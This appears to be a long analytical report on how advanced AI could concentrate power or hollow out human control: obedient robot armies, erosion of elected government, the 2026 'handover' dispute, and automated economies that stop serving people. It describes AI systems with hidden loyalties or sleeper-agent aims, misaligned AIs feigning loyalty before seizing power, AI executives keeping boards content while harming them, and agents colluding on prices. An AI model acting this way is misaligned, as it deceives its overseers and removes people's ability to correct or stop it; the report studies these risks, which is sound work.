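The most direct danger is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. If robots replaced soldiers, and AI replaced civil servants and other workers, people might no longer be able to stop a ruler by refusing orders or going on a general strike. Forethought describes how this might begin without anybody planning a coup. During a crisis with a rival country, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first if they conflict. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots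 may obey it.

Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 officers, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If machines that always obey replace all but 20 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or 82%. Real officers don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do. A coup can also survive a few refusals. But a ruler who needs only 20 officers also has far fewer people to pay, watch and frighten.

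AI systems might also refuse a ruler's orders. Forethought expects pressure on developers to make military and government AI follow the law, and the models in the PowerBench test refused some requests to take power from other people. However, 1,000 robots running the same model will mostly refuse or obey together when given the same instructions. Whoever trains the model therefore decides in advance whether they will obey, which officers used to decide for themselves. Training that makes the model reliably refuse illegal orders could protect the public better than human soldiers do, but without such training, that protection could disappear from the whole army at once.

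An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the law or the public while secretly serving one person. The generals who accept new equipment, the safety testers and the legislators who approve the budget could all still refuse such a system, but they would have no reason to because they couldn't see anything wrong with it. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company who has replaced the engineers with obedient AI. That AI workforce could give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty, and each generation could pass it on until an army bought a model that had it.

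As evidence, Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aim until they can act on it. These demonstrations show that a hidden aim is technically possible, but not how well one would survive a serious audit. Auditors would be at a disadvantage against a company whose technology was far ahead of theirs.

Someone with exclusive access to the most capable AI systems would not need experts who could refuse to help. Anyone who wants to take over a modern state now needs strategists, lawyers, propagandists and weapons engineers, and any of them might go to the police or a newspaper. An executive or senior official who alone controlled a far superior AI could get the same work done without telling anyone. People who wanted to resist would have no AI as capable. Forethought adds that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could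 keep other forces out of the fight, so a plotter might not have to wait until machines had replaced the whole army.

The argument closely resembles the better-known one about AI taking over by itself. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a short post introducing the report, compares the two. In both, people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power. The AI in the better-known argument is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in the other a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. Anyone who thinks superhuman AI could overpower a state therefore has reason to worry about both, and someone who expects researchers to solve alignment still has reason to worry about the second.

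### Erosion without a coup

A coup happens on a particular day, so courts can declare it illegal, foreign governments can refuse to recognise the new rulers, and soldiers who hesitate know what they are being asked to support. Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without such an event. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes influence over what people know and believe building up until a handful of people are "de facto controlling the political decisions that matter", while elections continue but have less and less effect on those decisions.

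Suppose AI agents have run a country's tax office for ten years, and the officials who used to write the audit rules have retired. An opposition party wins an election after promising to audit the largest companies first. The new minister gives the order, and the system replies that the change would cut revenue by 8%. Nobody in the ministry can check the figure, and the only outside experts work for the firm that supplies the system, so the minister drops the promise. The voters have replaced the government, but the new one can't do much with its victory because it can't see how the system reached its answer. If the figure was accurate, the voters have lost little. If the supplier had a reason to protect those companies, it has overruled an election, and a court could not easily identify a law it broke.

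The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Hadshar's version of the process ends with a few people in charge, but the gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave nobody in control.

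Erosion requires much less advanced technology than a coup, because it needs only advice that people can't check and can't do without, not robot soldiers. It also gives people more chances to change course, because every election, court case and budget is an opportunity to demand a system that outsiders can inspect. Voters don't yet seem passive about AI. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But the two processes could also combine, because a later leader could more easily seize a state that had gradually replaced its officials and soldiers with AI for the sake of efficiency.

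### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November 2026 essay from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future. More than half of that risk comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two most likely routes are an autocratic state pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes in which the leader of an AI company takes part add up to only about 8%. The main obstacle for a company is its own government, which can notice the threat and is strong enough to stop it. The US government's power over Anthropic in June 2026 fits this reasoning.

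The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. If someone thinks superintelligence this century is 60% likely and that, if it comes, there is a 50% chance of solving alignment, the estimate implies a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 7%, that the future goes this way. The figure leaves out futures in which alignment fails, and some of those could also begin with a human coup.

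nonplus says openly that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, and that the model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake in someone's reasoning, but it can't supply missing evidence. Results from such models can also swing widely. If a route has four steps and each has a 60% chance of succeeding, the route has a 13% chance overall. Raising each step to 70% almost doubles the result, to 24%, and nobody can tell 60% from 70% for events that have never happened. The order of the routes deserves more trust than the percentages, because it follows from something people can observe, namely that governments have armies and companies don't.

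A larger group of experts also ranked the danger highly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, reading one another's reasons between rounds. They placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe. The experts gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. Only four other risks stayed above 10% with those precautions.

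This doesn't confirm the 23%, because the experts answered a very different question. They looked five years ahead, while nonplus considered the whole future. Also, on the experts' scale, a harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's world GDP, and a country could suffer it without coming close to permanent rule by 25 people.

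The experts' other answers are another reason to treat their estimates with caution. Even with precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the experts needn't have believed the overall chance was that high. Still, many of them were probably thinking of harms well short of the end of self-government. The study describes its percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. Its results are good evidence that concern about concentrated power extends far beyond Forethought, but weak evidence of how likely a takeover is.

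### Albania's virtual minister

In the scenarios so far, AI mostly serves a person. A government could also give AI an office of its own, as Albania has done in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as the minister for public procurement. Since that January, Diella had helped citizens obtain official documents through the government's website. Rama said Diella would make public tenders completely free of corruption and that ministries would gradually hand over their decisions on tenders.

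Diella has a title but no legal responsibility. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and operating it, so a human politician answers for whatever it does. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. When Rama announced the appointment, the government gave no details of how people would supervise Diella or correct its mistakes. In October 2025 he said his party's members of parliament would get 83 AI assistants, which he called Diella's "children".

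Software can't take a bribe, which is an advantage in a country where public contracts have caused many scandals. But people still write the tender requirements, choose the data and give the system its instructions, and they can take bribes to favour a bidder. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the officials' conduct, not a decision by Diella, but it shows why a losing bidder would want to scrutinise the people behind the system as well as the system itself.

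In terms of the four abilities, Rama can refuse Diella's decisions and replace it whenever he likes. A losing bidder can do neither, and may not be able to see why it lost. If Diella did take over the tenders, the change would therefore look more like the prime minister's office gaining power over the ministries that used to award the contracts than like AI ruling Albania.

### The dispute over a handover

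In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued about a much larger transfer of power, in which people would deliberately let AI take control of society. Critics call this a "handover". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard, where he said the AI industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he believed people in the industry agreed because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good. He later published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

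Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) reports much the same view from an employee of a large AI company. He called permanent rule by a hopefully kind AI "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and was more afraid that everyone would die.

The dispute became public on November 25, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They start from cases like self-driving cars, where it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that AI drives more safely. By the same reasoning, they argue, if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take charge becomes irrational or even unethical.

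Rivals rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a New York Times conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. Axios stood by its report.

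Some of the disagreement is about what Amodei had said before. Mills quotes him as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, when talking about "life-critical, safety-critical cases". She also reports his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI agent already leaves some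 decisions to it.

Amodei's main defence is that AI can complete a task from beginning to end without governing society. The distinction is sound, and the four abilities help show where the line falls. When a car drives itself, its owner can stop using it, a regulator can order a recall, and accident figures from independent sources show whether it is safe. Almost everyone also agrees that fewer road deaths are better. An AI that decided how to divide a country's income would be different, because people disagree about what division is fair and no statistic could prove the AI right. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He added that the system could draw on human values, but people who disliked the result would still need a way to overrule it.

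His remarks on weapons are more relevant to coups. Mills reports that he told CBS in February that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first. He may be right, but Forethought expects this same competitive pressure to push armies into replacing soldiers too quickly. A democracy that built such weapons to defend itself against a foreign autocrat could lose one of its main protections against someone seizing power at home.

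OpenAI set out its own position on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The statement proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. The limits would directly restrict the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but they would be "evolving", which Stephen Downes (2026) calls a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point unless somebody outside the company can decide when the limits change.

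Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a real alternative to a handover, and that the only plan that avoids one without leading to something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have succeeded in recent decades by giving more of themselves over to machines. If that continues, an executive could sincerely oppose a handover and still help bring it about, so executives' public statements are poor evidence of what their companies will do. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support a handover, but this is one observer's estimate, not a survey.

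### What could stop a ruler with AI

A ruler with loyal AI would still need to know what was happening in the country. Dictators often get bad information because their subordinates are afraid of them. A governor who expects to lose his job over a poor harvest will exaggerate the harvest. AI could solve this problem by estimating the crop from satellite images. It would have more trouble finding out what people think. Suppose 80% of citizens oppose the ruler, but only 10% dare to write it in a message they expect the government to read. An AI that reads every message perfectly will find 10% opposition. It might learn more from what people do than from what they write, but frightened people change their behaviour too.

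A ruler with bad information is more likely to make mistakes, but he doesn't reliably lose power as a result. Several dictators have stayed in power through famines that their own policies caused. The population suffers first, and it would have fewer ways to respond if the ruler had robot soldiers.

Most rulers would also depend on whoever builds their AI. A president who replaces his generals with software from a foreign company would rely on engineers he can't arrest, as he could his generals. The company or its government could cut him off, as the US government did to Fable 5's foreign users in June 2026. The software could also have a hidden loyalty to someone else. A ruler who understood that risk might prefer to keep human officers, so the risk of hidden loyalties gives some protection against obedient AI armies.

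This obstacle is much smaller for leaders of the few countries that have their own advanced AI companies. They can threaten a company, nationalise it or offer its executives a share of power. Such an alliance is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimates. A ruler elsewhere could run a freely available model on his own computers, but he would still need to import the chips, and his AI would be somewhat behind the best.

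A ruler's rivals could use AI too. A president might ask an AI to search the constitution for loopholes, but a court or an opposition party with an equally good AI could find them as well and warn the public. Journalists could use AI to trace secret payments. Forethought considers the risk much greater when one project has far more capable systems than its competitors. If parliament, the courts and several companies all had comparable AI, a plotter would lose the advantage of exclusive access.

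However, having comparable advice does not give an institution comparable force. A court may have an excellent legal AI and still be unable to resist a president whose drones surround the building. Rivalry between countries can make this worse, because a government that fears a foreign power has an excuse to automate its army quickly and keep the details secret. The other major route that nonplus identifies is an autocracy winning such a race.

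Finally, the ruler might lose control of the AI. Forethought notes that plotters could unknowingly use misaligned systems that only pretend to be loyal. Their coup might work for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. By then the ruler would have dismissed the soldiers and officials who could have helped him resist it.

Developers aren't sure they can prevent this. Amodei warned in his November reply that letting AI build each new generation of AI with too little supervision could make AI advance faster than people can control. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people could stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor and contain the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Barak also thinks the current path won't achieve this, and doesn't know a good way to set the speed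 limit on progress that his plan would need.

A cautious ruler might therefore decide that human soldiers are safer than AI, because even if they are disloyal, they can't vastly outthink him. A ruler who expected to lose the next election and then go to prison might risk relying on AI anyway. The public would then lose its checks on the government, whether or not he kept control of the AI.

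## What happens to an economy run only to raise a number?

A ruler with obedient AI has a goal, even if it is only to stay in office, but an economy could also stop serving people without anyone directing it. In his Slate Star Codex essay on the "ascended economy", the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how this might happen to a company that makes electric car batteries.

At first, everyone involved has their own reason for taking part. The inventor believes that technology improves life, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The customer is a mother who buys an electric car to take her child to soccer practice.

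The company then replaces the inventor with a program that designs batteries, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change raises profit. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the batteries no longer serve the mother either, because the company now sells them for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. Its output and profits could have risen at every step. If the same thing happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that supplied other automated companies, and the economy would keep building mines and railways that did nothing for anyone.

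Most of these changes are harmless to customers. As long as the mother buys the car and people own the shares, a company with no human employees still serves human wants, perhaps better than before. It stops doing so only when people are neither its owners nor its final customers.

### Steel for robots, robots for steel

Alexander's simplest example of an economy without final customers has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product to the other.

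Suppose each robot mines enough for one tonne of steel a year, and a new robot takes two tonnes. Ten robots produce ten tonnes in the first year, which is enough for five more robots. The next year 15 robots produce 15 tonnes, and the total rises to 22.5, counting one that is half built. After *t* years there are

R(t) = 10 × 1.5^t

robots, or about 577 after ten years. This assumes that robots never wear out. If a fraction *d* of them broke down each year, the number would grow by 0.5 − *d*, so the loop would shrink if more than half broke.

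National accounts would record a boom. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. A new mining robot counts as investment, and its price already includes the steel used to make it. If a robot costs $100,000, the two companies add $500,000 to GDP in the first year. Their contribution grows 50% a year, reaching $19.2 million in the tenth, while consumption stays at zero.

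GDP statistics correctly count a robot that will only ever help make more robots as investment, just as they count a machine that will make bicycles next year. In the year they are built, the two look the same in the statistics. Investment is normally a good sign because people expect to consume something later as a result. A government that watched only GDP would miss the problem, but it could detect it by also checking consumption, which would not have changed.

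It is possible to design a measure that ignores the loop. The computer scientist David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which people neither make anything nor manage anything. He proposes that it should maximise

V = Σ pᵢ·xᵢ

where xᵢ is the amount of good *i* that reaches consumers, and pᵢ is the price they pay for it. Goods used only inside production have a price of zero in this sum. The robots and the steel therefore add nothing to V, however many of them there are.

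The companies would still need prices to trade steel with each other. McAllester uses a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that these prices can come from the calculation itself, with steel priced by what it contributes to the goods people buy. Under the best plan, every process in use breaks even at these prices, and no unused process would make a profit. Separate profit-seeking companies could therefore run a fully automated economy without a central planner and still serve consumers.

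This is a useful answer to the claim that full automation must lead to Alexander's outcome. However, V gives more weight to a rich person's purchases than to a poor person's, a problem that McAllester mentions and sets aside. His model also describes a single moment, so a steel mill that will supply car factories in three years adds as little to V today as the pointless robots do. Anyone using the measure would need a way to value the future. McAllester leaves open whether AI systems told to raise V might find ways to do so without serving people.

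### How people could drop out of the chain

One of Alexander's two objections to his own story is that every company should serve somebody's wants, directly or indirectly. The first companies must sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on. Nobody wants a loop of steel and robots, so nobody would pay to set one up except by accident.

Alexander's other objection is that people are the "stockholders of last resort". One fund may own the battery company and another may own that fund, but the money originally came from a person. He isn't sure this always holds, and the law could change it. Argentina's original company bill, for example, would have allowed automated companies with no shareholders.

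He answers both objections by arguing that small deviations could add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and each layer serves the next slightly imperfectly, the mine could end up doing something nobody wants. As a possible present-day example, he mentions plans to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time signals take to cross the Atlantic. He can't say whose needs the platforms would serve.

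Deviations add up most when they go in the same direction. Suppose a hundred people stand in a line, and each tries to face the same way as the person in front but is off by one degree. If everyone errs to the left, the last person is off by 100 degrees. If each errs left or right at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the last person is typically off by only about ten. Alexander's argument therefore holds only if all the layers share some bias, such as a preference for whatever is easiest to count.

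Buyers also correct many deviations. If the mine's steel is too brittle for batteries, the battery company buys from somebody else. Only deviations that buyers can't detect or don't mind pass down the chain. This makes a hundred-layer drift less likely than the arithmetic suggests, but doesn't rule it out. For example, a fund that judges companies by quarterly profit will accept profit from trading with other funds.

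The engineer Eric Drexler has pointed to a bias of this kind that also affects ordinary companies. Raising a company's share price is different from benefiting its shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by trapping customers who also own its shares. Suppose an investor owns 1% of each of two rival companies, both worth $100 million. If one gains $20 million in value by ruining the other, she makes $200,000 on her stake in the winner and loses her $1 million stake in the other.

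Human managers also try to raise share value, but they and their shareholders need air to breathe. Alexander imagines an automated company that pursues this goal literally and has no reason to keep its shareholders alive, provided that other automated investors would buy the shares. He doesn't expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably transform the world while still in the laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it.

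### The production web

Competition is a stronger reason to expect people to lose a whole economy than drift or accident, which are both weak reasons. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how competition could cause this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021. He imagines that software companies start selling "management assistants", and managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of their work. Companies that automate make decisions and deals faster, and the others fall behind.

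Over time, automated companies in mining, property, construction, energy and manufacturing come to supply one another with everything they need. Critch calls this network a production web. It also sells people many very cheap goods, which pleases them, and regulators applying the consumer-harm test in US competition law find no harm. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the web for food and power and can't shut it down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

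Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep pace by automating too, and countries that regulate the companies strictly either relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, which Critch compares to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up. Similarly, switching off one company or correcting one AI system would not stop the process, because competitors would take its place.

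*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that speed gives automated companies a reason to deal with each other. A steel company's software learns that automated suppliers answer in seconds and human ones in hours, so it stops buying from the human ones. When some governments require human oversight of big decisions, others offer the companies tax breaks, because the companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals.

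The "flash crash" of 2010 is a small real precedent for harm that no single company caused. According to *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off US share values within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash supports the claim that automated systems can together produce results that none of their owners intended. But the recovery depended on people still being able to intervene, and the crash is little evidence of whether a whole economy could drift for years without anyone stopping it.

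In Critch and Russell's version, the companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by copying human business leaders. None of these goals includes keeping people alive and well, so an economy could stop serving people without maximising any one number.

### At which step do the owners lose out?

Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, thought Critch's story had a gap. If the AI running each company does what the shareholders want, he argued, the company will automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it can, as in the story, but it will then use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked Critch to name a decision by which one of these AIs stops benefiting people.

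Critch answered with an example. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors, and competition law may prevent the boards from agreeing to slow down together.

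Christiano replied that such an AI was plainly misaligned, because it isn't doing what the board wants if it keeps the board happy day to day while knowing that its actions will end in the members' deaths. Critch objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. If a system is 99.99% aligned and the errors multiply over a million steps, almost no alignment is left. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but said that the systems in the story could do much better for their owners, knew it and didn't care. He considered that a large failure by any standard.

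They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people. Critch thought that companies interested only in growing would beat those that spent money on human needs. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose nearly everyone reinvests 99% of their income, one family reinvests 95%, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. By the time the average fortune has grown 10,000-fold, the family's has grown by

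10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

times. The family's share of the world's wealth has fallen by about 31% (Christiano's rough figure was a half), but it is thousands of times richer and has spent 5% of its income on itself all along. If people needed to spend half their income to live, the gap would be much larger, and the family would keep only about 1% of its original share. But in an economy that rich, keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a tiny fraction of income.

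Critch then described two rival cultures. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency gains influence and strengthens that culture, so the other culture copies it. Small advantages add up until these groups control both cultures. Christiano asked why the efficient group should win, when people who care about human welfare can also invest and automate. He also asked why the Chinese and American makers of some product would cooperate better than China and the United States do. A company that gave its discoveries to foreign rivals would lose money.

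Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that governments would intervene. A few powerful countries have most of the world's economic and military strength, and their leaders don't want to die. If honest AI advisers warned them that the economy was about to kill everyone, the leaders could regulate it or agree on limits with one another. Critch still thought there was at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

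The exchange ended without agreement. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both gained, and said he would collect the main confusions in a new post. Christiano was still waiting for an example of cooperation that would let the companies overwhelm the societies that created them. In Andon Labs' 2026 vending contest, the agents readily agreed on prices with one another and then broke the agreements, which gives some support to both positions.

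Christiano made the stronger argument about the individual company. An AI that knows its owner is about to run out of water and keeps building factories without warning her is not serving her, and competition doesn't explain its silence. But Critch was right that a warning may not be enough. Every board could know where things were heading and still need a government to stop all the companies at once. The disaster therefore seems to require both that AI systems serve their owners badly and that governments fail to act in time. Preventing either failure would make it much less likely.

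Critch later gave a different answer to Christiano's question. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024), he wrote that some people would knowingly let machines replace humanity. He estimated from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that 1% to 10% of AI developers might accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. Perfectly obedient AI would not help against them, because it would do what they asked. Critch put the chance that humanity would gradually hand over the economy and die out as a result at 50%, in addition to a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of an early system.

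These are one person's forecasts, and the estimate about developers comes from informal conversations. A few per cent of developers are also far from controlling the world economy. As one reader replied to Critch, people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the economic and political power. But the newer argument closes the gap that Christiano found, because it no longer requires an AI to betray its owner.

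### Machines that make too many machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes describe how people could lose out even if there are no rival cultures and no owners who want humanity replaced. They model an economy in which the AI inside each machine decides how much of the machine's output goes into new machines and how much into goods for people. Each machine copies its own software into every machine it builds. People can't rewrite the software, but they own the electricity, which is in fixed supply, and they can unplug a machine.

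Machines in the model wear out after one round of production. An ideal machine builds exactly one replacement and otherwise makes goods for people. Suppose a copying error produces a machine that builds slightly more than one copy of itself. Each copy has the same error, so this type could come to outnumber the others, as a gene spreads when its carriers have more offspring.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop the faulty machines from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for the faulty type, so companies stop giving it enough electricity and it dies out. If buyers can't tell the types apart at all, the faulty machines get as much electricity as the others and spread.

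Ely and Szentes are most interested in the cases in between, where buyers see an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine has built. Suppose the reading can be wrong by at most *a*, and owners scrap all the copies whenever it is too high to have come from an ideal machine. If a faulty machine builds *h* copies, the average number that survive is

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G gives the probability that the reading looks normal. Let *a* be 0.1, with small errors more common than large ones. A machine that builds 1.1 copies gives itself away half the time, so only 0.55 copies survive on average and the type dies out. A machine that builds 1.01 copies gives itself away only 0.5% of the time. On average 1.005 of its copies survive, so the type spreads.

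A more accurate reading detects the fault in this machine but misses a smaller fault in another. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the readings are perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which the machines make only machines. The table gives an invented example in which the economy has 1,000 units of electricity and *H* machines produce 4,000*H*/(*H* + 1,000) units of output.

| Machines | Total output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
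|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,667 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

At constant prices, output rises by half while consumption falls to zero. Net domestic product, which subtracts the value of worn-out equipment, would show the problem here by falling from 1,000 to zero. It wouldn't show the problem in Alexander's robot loop, where the number of working robots actually grows.

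The theorem describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In the example, a type that began as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to make up half of all machines. If the readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading type would need about a hundred times as long. Factory equipment would effectively never reach even 2,800 generations, but software that copies itself every day would do so in less than eight years.

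Buyers in the model also use very little of the information they could have. Each price depends on a single reading of the machine that built the one for sale. If somebody kept and averaged a thousand readings from one line of machines, an excess of 0.01 would stand out clearly. Owners could also install clean software from a trusted copy instead of letting each machine pass its own software to the machines it builds.

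The least realistic part is the ending, in which people supply all their electricity and get nothing back. Real owners would cut the power long before then if they still could. The model leaves this out because it fixes the electricity supply and has people sell it at any price. Its result is still useful because economists normally expect competition to remove wasteful producers. In the model, competition doesn't remove producers whose waste is too small to detect, so somebody has to inspect the machines.

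### Can an economy run without consumers?

A common objection to all these stories is that companies need customers. One reader of Alexander's essay accepted that software could replace managers and investors, but argued that it could not replace consumers, because there were seven billion of them. Even if nearly everyone lost their income, a few million extremely rich people would still own the machines and want things.

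The objection fails as a claim about what is possible. Nothing in the national accounts requires consumption to be more than zero, and the steel and robot companies can stay in business by selling only to each other. A buyer has to be able to pay, but it can be a machine. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents that needed energy to keep operating produced things and traded with one another, although nobody had given them economic instructions. The researchers built in the need for energy, so the experiments don't show that such demand would arise on its own or grow to the size of an economy.

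The objection is much stronger as a claim about what is likely, partly because machines would have to do everything. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a growth model in which a fully automated economy grows in line with its computing power and robots, while tasks that still need people hold back a partly automated one. If the robot loop needed one human mechanic for every hundred robots, it could grow only as fast as it found mechanics. The mechanics would also spend their wages on things like food and bicycles, so the economy would have consumers again.

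Owners are a bigger obstacle. Anyone who owned the robot loop could sell some of the steel to a car factory and buy a car. Consumption would stay at zero only if every owner either reinvested everything forever, which hardly anyone would choose to do, or lost the ability to take anything out. Christiano described how losing that ability might feel in an interview with Filan (2021). A person is immensely rich on paper and gives instructions, but nothing ever seems to happen, and she can't find out why or whom to hold responsible. She still appears in the records as an owner and a consumer. This is an alignment failure, and it could happen without a production web.

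A much smaller role for consumers is easier to imagine, and it need not be bad. If the US economy grew a hundredfold while consumer spending fell from 70% of it to 1%, people would still consume 43% more than they do today. Alexander jokes that the machines might bring rich people glacier water from Pluto, which would be absurdly wasteful but would still benefit someone.

Companies that don't serve people become dangerous when they compete with people for the same resources. A family can live comfortably beside a huge robot industry until the industry needs the farmland or electricity the family uses and can pay a hundred times as much for it. The family may then be worse off even though its income hasn't fallen. Property rights and taxes could protect the family, as long as a government is willing and able to enforce them.

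People could also remain customers and get less and less of what they want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which output soars while automated systems use real resources to satisfy measurable proxies and people lose influence. For example, a school might buy AI tutoring that raises test scores every year while its pupils understand less. The sales figures would look normal because the school would really be paying for the tutoring. This seems more likely than a closed loop of machines, because it requires only that people have trouble judging what they buy, not that they vanish from the economy. The paper argues that people can avoid a Hollow Economy if they invest in ways to check the automated systems' work.

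The best-known image of the extreme case comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels, with no conscious being left to benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". His image depends on the machines having no experiences. If AI systems could enjoy things or suffer, an economy of machines trading with machines might serve them rather than only raise a number, though it could still be a disaster for people. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from the outside whether such an economy would serve anyone.

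## Has a single measure ever taken over an institution or a society?

No government has run a whole society to raise one number. But several have rewarded officials for raising a figure until the pursuit did great harm, and some institutions have reorganised themselves around a score. In each case, it helps to ask what people measured, who gained from a higher figure, what they neglected, and what ended the episode.

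### Soviet output targets

The best-known story about a bad target involves a Soviet nail factory that nobody has identified. In the story, the factory made thousands of tiny, useless nails when planners counted nails, then a single giant nail when they switched to weight. The giant nail seems to come from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

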